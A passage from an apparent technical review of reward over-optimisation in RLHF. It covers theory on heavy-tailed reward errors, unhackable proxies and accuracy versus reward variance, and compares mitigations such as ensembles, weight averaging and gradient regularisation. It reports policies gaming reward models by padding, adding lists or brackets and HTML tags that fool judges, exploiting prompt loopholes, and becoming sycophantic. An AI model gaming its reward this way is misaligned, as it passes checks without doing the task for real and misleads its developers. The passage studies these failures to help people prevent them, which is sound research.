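Rarer outputs can produce the same gain in mean reward with less KL divergence, provided their scores grow fast enough as they get rarer. Suppose another output has a probability of one in a billion and an erroneous score of a million. Raising its probability to one in ten thousand adds the same 100 to the mean reward and increases the KL divergence by only about 0.001 nats.

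Kwa and colleagues turn this into a general construction. Pick a high threshold *t* and raise the total probability of scores above it to *c*/*t*. This adds at least about *c* to the mean reward, and the cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence falls towards zero as *t* increases. With an exponential tail, where *P*(*U* > *t*) = *e*^(−*t*), the logarithm equals *t* and the divergence stays near *c* nats however large *t* is. Their theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean and any chosen reward level and divergence limit, some policy has a mean reward above that level and a divergence below that limit. The theorem covers language models because a policy builds text by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not require the error to be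 independent of quality.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the starting policy must have almost the same average quality. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Optimisation works much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, if quality has no upper bound. The best policy's multiplier for each response, *e*^(*U*/β), is the product of *e*^(*V*/β) and *e*^(*Z*/β). Because *V* and *Z* are independent, each factor shifts only its own variable, so quality keeps rising however large the errors get. If both variables are normal, the mean of *V* becomes Var(*V*)/β and the mean error becomes Var(*Z*)/β, which divides the gain as in the regressional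 formula.

They found the same contrast when they replaced the KL penalty with a simple score threshold. When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because nearly every response that passes owes its high score to a huge error. Moderate selection can still improve quality, but extreme selection loses that gain, so heavy tails can make quality rise and then fall even when error and quality are unrelated.

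These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. A run that samples 100,000 responses from the starting policy has only about a 10% chance of producing a given one-in-a-million output, and it can't reinforce an output that never appears. Kwa and colleagues accept that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target. In that case, once the proxy reward is large, making the exploits more extreme may raise it more than using the same divergence to improve the answers. They support this with a toy model, not a proof.

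### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama text were both roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

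Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed to break language models' safeguards. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward, which is far more divergence for far less reward than 100 points for 0.08 nats.

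The tests are decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but they can't rule it out. A sample of 16,000 has less than a 2% chance of containing a particular one-in-a-million output, and the directed search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured the whole score rather than the error, though a heavy-tailed error would normally make the whole score heavy-tailed. Other reward models, including the ones in Gao's experiments, may have different tails.

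If reward-model error is typically light-tailed, Gao's results are harder to explain. Light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not cause over-optimisation, yet the gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on quality.

### When errors depend on quality

One of their examples shows how little dependence this takes. True quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The reward model is exactly right about responses whose quality is below −1 or above 1. For those in between, it adds normally distributed error with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model has no bias towards good or bad responses.

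Keeping only responses that score at least 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the average to 0.57, and raising it to 3 lowers it to 0.34. An excellent response can score 3 only by having a true value of 3, which is very rare, whereas a mediocre one needs a moderately large error. High scores therefore come mostly from mediocre responses. (At much higher thresholds the average creeps back up towards 1, and not to 0 as the paper states, but it never grows without limit as it would under independence.)

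*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and shows that longer tails in the error favour the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi later found that dependence between error and quality can reverse this effect. In their example, quality has a minimum of zero, the error is heavy-tailed, and the worst responses tend to get the largest errors. As the score threshold rises, average quality falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the tail is thinner. Doubling the threshold cuts average quality to about a quarter for one setting of the tail, and to about an eighth for a thinner tail.

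Whether the error depends on true quality also affects how far quality can fall. If the two are independent, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to pass a score threshold, so the responses that pass cannot be worse on average than the starting policy's, whatever the error's distribution. The same argument covers best-of-n sampling. A fall below the starting level therefore suggests errors that favour bad responses. The legal-reasoning model that ended up less accurate than it started fits this pattern, although reinforcement learning can also reduce quality through side effects on responses it never scored.

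### Proxies that cannot mislead

All of this depends on the distribution of errors, which a developer seldom knows. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe under any method of optimisation. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward:

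$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if choosing a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards just the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

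Language models write different responses with different probabilities instead of making one fixed choice, which makes unhackability far harder to achieve. Suppose responses A, B and C have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and a reward model scores them 10, 4 and 0. Its accuracy is 100% because it ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always writes B has a true value of 6 and a proxy reward of 4. A policy that writes A half the time and C the other half averages 5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the average true value, because the reward model gets the size of the gaps between responses wrong.

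Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If policies can assign any probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same reward and so cannot guide training. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite, as when a developer chooses among a handful of finished models, there is always a useful but imperfect proxy that is unhackable.

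Despite the theorem, full optimisation in the example with A, B and C would still end at A, the best response. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. The theorem also does not strictly apply to a neural network, which has far too few parameters to produce every possible distribution over long texts. But it does show that accuracy on pairs is not enough by itself to make a reward safe to optimise without limit.

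*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and optimising it must produce a policy with a lower true reward than the starting one. If the true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than at the start, the policy is over-optimised but does not meet this definition.

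More recent theory accounts for the amount of optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the proxy as a limited number of bits of information about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy brings about a catastrophe. But for any number of bits above zero, some proxy lets an agent suitably constrained by a KL penalty improve on the present level, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. Together, the two results resemble the measured rise and fall. A developer would still have to find that proxy and the right strength of constraint.

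### Rewards with an upper and lower limit

Many rewards used in practice, such as a judge's mark out of ten or a final-answer reward of 0 or 1, have fixed limits, so catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form can't occur with them. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, changing 1% of outputs can add at most 0.01 to the mean reward, so no output can score high enough to make the change worthwhile. The size of the limit matters more than its existence. A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a highest score because it has finitely many possible inputs, but if that score is 10,000, the earlier example still works.

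Bounding the reward also weakens the incentive to exploit any one rare output. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can multiply a response's probability by at most *e*^(1/β). For β = 0.1 this is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million output can reach a probability of about 2%. For β = 0.05 it is nearly 500 million, so the bound no longer restricts such an output.

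If true quality also lies between 0 and 1, then by Pinsker's inequality its average can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, quality can fall by at most 0.1. At 2 nats, the limit is 1, which is the whole scale, and Gao's experiments went well beyond 2 nats. Because quality now has a ceiling, unlimited improvement is no longer possible even when the error is light-tailed and independent.

Bounded scores do nothing about dependence between error and quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting policy writes two of them 49% of the time each, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third 2% of the time, with a true quality of 0.4. A superficial feature that the reward model partly relies on is strongest in the third answer, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. When two different answers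 come from the starting policy, the reward model orders them correctly 92% of the time. Best-of-n sampling against it would give these averages:

| Samples (*n*) | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, sampling mostly replaces the 0.6 answer with the 0.9 one. With more samples, the rare answer appears more often, and it is selected whenever it appears. From 19 samples onwards, the result is worse than the starting policy. Every score is between 0 and 1, so this decline does not depend on a tail of extreme scores.

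Skalse and colleagues' theorem also applies to bounded rewards, because they proved it for settings with finitely many states and actions. Limiting the reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares for profit. If its developer clips the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

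## Methods that limit over-optimisation and how far they work

Developers can try to limit over-optimisation by restricting how far the policy moves, improving the reward, changing how the policy learns from it, or collecting new preference labels. Some of these methods correct the reward model's errors, while others only make the policy slower to exploit them, which postpones the peak in quality.

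### Staying near the starting policy

The KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's scores, so a policy that moves far enough can still exploit any error in them.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size and found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

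Later experiments gave partly different results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies against single reward models that were trained on noisy labels. A penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated the decline in gold score but significantly reduced quality. This fits Gao's account, in which the penalty limits both good and bad changes to the policy.

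*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from a KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and used GPT-4.1 Nano to judge how often the answers beat reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% of comparisons with the penalty and 44.2% without it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model won 27.6% with it and 21.7% without it. The researchers stopped runs early based on the win rate in training, so the two versions should have done about equally well if the penalty were only a form of early stopping. However, they had tuned the penalty's strength, which gave that version an extra chance to do well.

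The penalty can also hurt performance when the reward is hard to exploit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues used a program to check the answers and their format. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. Some developers, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, have dropped the penalty for rewards of this kind.

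### Combining several reward models

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them may score badly with the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores *r*₁ to *r*ₖ in three ways: by taking the mean, by taking the minimum, and by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

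$$r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Here is an invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off-topic answer | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −1.12 |
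| Padded answer | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Model 1 scores the off-topic answer so much too high that the answer's mean score rises above the sound answer's. Using either the minimum score or the disagreement penalty puts the sound answer back above the off-topic one. Neither method helps with the padded answer, because all three models score it too high.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, they saw no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum or the disagreement penalty. With the plain mean, the gold score fell when they flipped a quarter of the training labels. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. In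 reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 prevented the decline for all 3,000 training steps with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed twenty times that weight.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which differed only in their random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time on both summarisation and helpful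 dialogue. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, and overrated one another's picks.

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. In best-of-n summarisation, summaries selected by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with different pretraining reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell most often for policies trained on single reward models and least often for those trained on ensembles with different pretraining. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking.

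Some hacks survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for examples far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

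The difference in labels probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Coste and colleagues added random noise to a gold model's choices, and separately trained models can fit random noise in different ways. People's choices also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every model can learn these tendencies, and a policy can then exaggerate them.

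Combining scores is also difficult because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. One model may score every response to a prompt five points lower than the others do. An ensemble that takes the minimum score would then always use that model's score, so it would work like a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

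### Averaging the models' weights

An ensemble of five must run five reward models on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this cost by averaging the models' parameters, or weights, to make a single reward model:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging the weights of these reward models works because they all start from the same pretrained model and their weights stay close enough together that the averaged model is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average. Averaging two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless one. The researchers varied the learning rate, the order of the data and the exact starting checkpoint so that the models would make different errors.

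"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" argues that averaging the weights of several reward models copes better with wrong labels than averaging their scores. Each model memorises mislabelled examples in its own way. Averaging the weights dilutes what the models don't share, so it reduces this memorisation more than averaging the scores does.

When policies were trained for summarisation with single reward models, the control reward, a separate measure of quality, rose and then fell. Averaging the weights of more reward models, up to ten, raised the peak and delayed the decline. A policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge in those comparisons was the same kind of prompted PaLM model that had labelled the training data, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

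Weight averaging needs models with shared pretraining, and shared pretraining made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues less diverse. Averaging can reduce errors that vary between training runs, but errors from the common starting model or the preference data are likely to remain. A kind of ensemble that needs less compute raises the same concern. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers and obtained gold rewards similar to those from three complete reward models. But the three outputs depend on the same internal features, so none of them can reflect anything those features leave out.

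### Changing the reward itself

Instead of combining scores, a developer can transform them. One common transformation compares a response *y* with a reference response *y*₀ to the same prompt and squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y_0))}}$$

The shaped reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the response *y* to the reference *y*₀. A response that scores 3 points above the reference gets about 0.95, and one that scores 10 points above it gets 0.99995. Moving from the first to the second raises the policy's reward by 7 points without shaping, but by less than 0.05 with it. Like any tight limit on the reward, shaping therefore leaves the policy little incentive to seek rare, very high scores.

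Shaping does not change the order of responses to a prompt. If the reference scores 0, the sound answer in the table above, which has a mean of 2.0, gets 0.88 after shaping and the padded answer gets 0.95, so best-of-n sampling would still choose the padded answer. In reinforcement learning, shaping can slow the move towards padding but can't reverse the preference for it.

A more targeted correction removes the influence of a known flaw such as length. The simplest version subtracts a penalty from the reward for each extra word. ODIN (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that is as unrelated to length as possible. It uses only the second to train the policy. Results depend on the kind of correction. *AutoRule* (2025) compared two length-adjusted versions of GRPO training on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. After step 52, the win rate of one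 fell, as did that of the unadjusted version, while the other's stayed high. Each test used only 128 examples, so small differences are weak evidence.

Correcting for length can remove a real error, but a developer has to know whether the reward favours longer or shorter answers. A fixed penalty on long answers would have worsened the factual summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, which were already becoming too short.

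InfoRM, another 2024 method, is meant to work without developers choosing in advance which flaw to correct. It trains the reward model with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about a response can reach the final score, so as to keep what helps predict people's choices and discard the rest. This should help remove irrelevant details, but the bottleneck is less likely to discard length if length predicts preference in the comparison data. The error then appears only when the policy makes its answers longer than any in the data.

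Current reward models still have many separate flaws. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit the reward. Averaged across types of hack, the models preferred the good response between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. When the hack removed an answer's hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response only 21.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of hack. A developer who corrects the reward for length could still end up with a policy that sounds more certain than it should.

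### Changing how the policy learns

Several methods from 2026 try to steer the policy away from the reward model's mistakes without changing the reward model itself. Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the proxy reward. For example, adding a few brackets to a wrong answer might raise a judge's score from 1 to 5. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, such a jump must be an error in the score.

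To favour flatter regions, they subtract a penalty based on the gradient, which measures how steeply the average proxy reward *J* changes as the policy's parameters φ change:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_{\phi} J(\phi)\|^2$$

Gradient regularisation estimates the effect of its penalty by calculating the gradient twice, at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones. On the general-instruction task, the 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with gradient regularisation and 52.8% when trained with a KL penalty.

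The difference was greater when a small language model judged GSM8K answers, even though the judge was given the correct ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy began with 37.5% accuracy, which fell to 1.9% after training without any restraint but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In similar runs with a smaller policy, unrestrained training produced excessive brackets and invented HTML tags that led the judge to give undeserved rewards, and the gradient grew as the reward hacking began.

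A related method periodically replaces the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. On summarisation, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as measured by a gold reward model. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not achieve the same result. But for the largest Qwen model in the comparison, the resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

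The theory behind these methods covers policies with continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The theory also doesn't rule out exploits in broad, flat regions of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage hacking in that case, although they did not see this happen.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a possible example of this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that the model could use to earn the reward. They measured true performance with the loophole removed.

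Their own remedy first trains the model briefly on clean examples, then finds the main directions in which this training changed each parameter matrix. It finds them with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ranked by size. During reinforcement learning, the method keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. A comparison between a clean run and a hacking run motivated this approach. The average similarity between the main direction of change at step 20 and the one at step 80 was around 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run.

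| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, one kept | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, ten kept | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, perhaps because a loophole that works on every problem doesn't have to form a sharp peak. Restricting the update to trusted directions did much better over the same period, but with five or ten directions the model began hacking at about step 200. If the stated batch size counts responses, as it usually does, two epochs (passes through the training problems) take about 190 steps, so the table stops just before that point. With one direction, hacking did not take hold within 400 steps. Deng and colleagues present the study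 as preliminary. It covers one model and one loophole, and the method needs clean training examples, which are hard to obtain for tasks where nobody can reliably check the answers.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on whether each update pushes in the right direction. If an error gives a bad response a positive advantage instead of a negative one, training reinforces it. Their method calculates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip each sign:

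$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Here *A*ⱼ is the response's advantage, *h*ⱼ is the list of features that the last layer uses to score it, and *h̄* is the average of those lists for the group. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. With ε = 0.08, the first keeps 84% of its advantage and the second, more unusual one keeps 20%.

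In experiments on summarisation and general instructions, this method had the highest win rate in most settings, again according to a gold model. It needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data. But the calculation considers only changes to the last layer. If the reward model's features make a padded answer look clearly better, the answer's advantage will stay positive under these changes and the policy will still learn to pad.

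### New labels on the policy's current responses

Fresh preference labels can correct errors that the old data didn't reveal. The developer samples responses from the partly trained policy, asks people to compare them, retrains the reward model and continues training the policy. If the policy has begun to pad its answers, the new comparisons will include padded ones, and the reward model can learn that extra length no longer helps.

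Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes the gain for a distance of *d*/*k*, so the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

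Relabelling over *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score, which makes the peak *k* times further away and *k* times higher. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 after one round, and would peak at 5.44 at a distance of 10.9 after four. Using this formula in effect means assuming that every round can repeat the first round's success.

Adding rounds can't keep raising the score indefinitely. The formula implies that it could, because its slope is infinite at the start of each round, so a developer could reach any score within a fixed distance by dividing that distance into enough rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds but did not test this. They also noted that relabelling leaves α unchanged, so relabelling doesn't recover the gains lost to ordinary noise in the reward model.

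The labels have to be new as well as the responses. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments, a fixed judge labelled the policy's new stories, and over-optimisation still occurred. Ono and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative that gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. This makes better use of existing labels, but helps little if the policy now writes responses unlike any that people compared.

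New human labels can't correct errors in people's judgement, such as the preference for agreeable answers that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Repeated rounds of labelling could even reinforce such a bias, since a policy that learns to please its raters will produce responses they find harder to fault. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them.

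## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its verdict accuracy on pairs of responses held out of its training. Public leaderboards such as RewardBench rank reward models the same way. Both practices assume that a reward model that orders more pairs correctly will also train a better policy.

Accuracy is nearly enough for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

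### The same ranking with different gaps

Razin and colleagues set accuracy beside a second quantity, reward variance. For a given prompt and policy, this is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the responses that a policy is likely to write. The same reward model can therefore produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

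Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy, but the variance of the scores is about 0.0000007 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

To see why this matters, take a very simple policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. A higher logit makes the answer more likely. Under policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate

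$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the policy's current average reward. The best answer's logit starts to rise at a rate of 0.17 under the second reward model and 0.0003 under the first. Every update is 500 times smaller under the first, so the policy takes 500 times as long to reach the same point.

With a KL penalty, the two reward models also lead to different final policies. If β is 0.1, the best policy under the second reward model gives the top answer 99.3% of the time. The best policy under the first gives it 33.7% of the time, barely more often than the starting policy.

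### A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow

Razin and colleagues prove a more general version for policies that, like language models, build text token by token. Let *t*_γ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by γ. Then

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, the average runs over the training prompts, and Ω means "at least a constant times". If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. In the three-answer example the variances differ by a factor of 250,000, so the bound differs by a factor of 63. The true factor was 500, which is consistent because the theorem gives only a minimum. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

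The proof builds on an earlier result that the gradient almost vanishes when reward variance is low. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small. The gradient therefore stays small for a long time, which makes training slow.

A second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One is perfectly accurate, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by γ. The other gets almost every pair wrong but achieves the same increase fairly quickly, because it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. Suppose a reward model puts the best of 1,000 possible responses first but ranks the other 999 in reverse. It orders only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 0.2%, yet the policy it trains moves towards the best response. The time needed depends on how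 often the starting policy already produces that response.

At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. The proof of the second theorem also uses a simple policy with a separate logit for each response. Both theorems assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

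### Training with more and less accurate rewards

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground-truth reward. They trained five proxies on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth proxy kept ArmoRM's ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

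| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

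They then trained the policy against each reward for six epochs. The perfectly accurate proxy with reduced gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, one learned proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the ground-truth reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

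After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures cover only six proxy reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlations shouldn't be taken as typical. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares.

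Another experiment used four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model produced the highest true reward depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on RewardBench had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it increased its own score the most but didn't lead to a higher true reward, because high variance speeds up training towards outputs the reward model scores highly, whether or not their true reward is high.

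### Whether rescaling solves the problem

Subtracting 0.5 from each score and multiplying the result by 500 makes the slow reward model in the three-answer example identical to the fast one. Multiplying every reward by *c* multiplies the variance by *c*², so low variance might seem to be only a matter of units.

In plain gradient training, this has the same effect as taking steps *c* times larger and dividing the strength of the KL penalty by *c*. Some training methods already make a similar adjustment. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so it would give the three answers the same advantages under either reward model. Gao and colleagues thought rescaling their proxies would probably not have affected reinforcement learning, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the scale of the loss.

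The exact 500-fold difference therefore applies only to an idealised case. Rescaling helps less when training estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses. If the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, and rescaling enlarges the noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. They leave open whether subtler methods, such as sampling more responses per prompt or training the reward model to leave wider gaps, would help.

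A common scale also doesn't guarantee useful gaps between the scores of responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model might give gibberish −1 and expert answers 1, yet give nearly equal scores to everything a mediocre policy writes. Scaling up all the scores would widen those gaps, but it would also magnify any large errors on rare responses.

### Errors that slow training and errors that help

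Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

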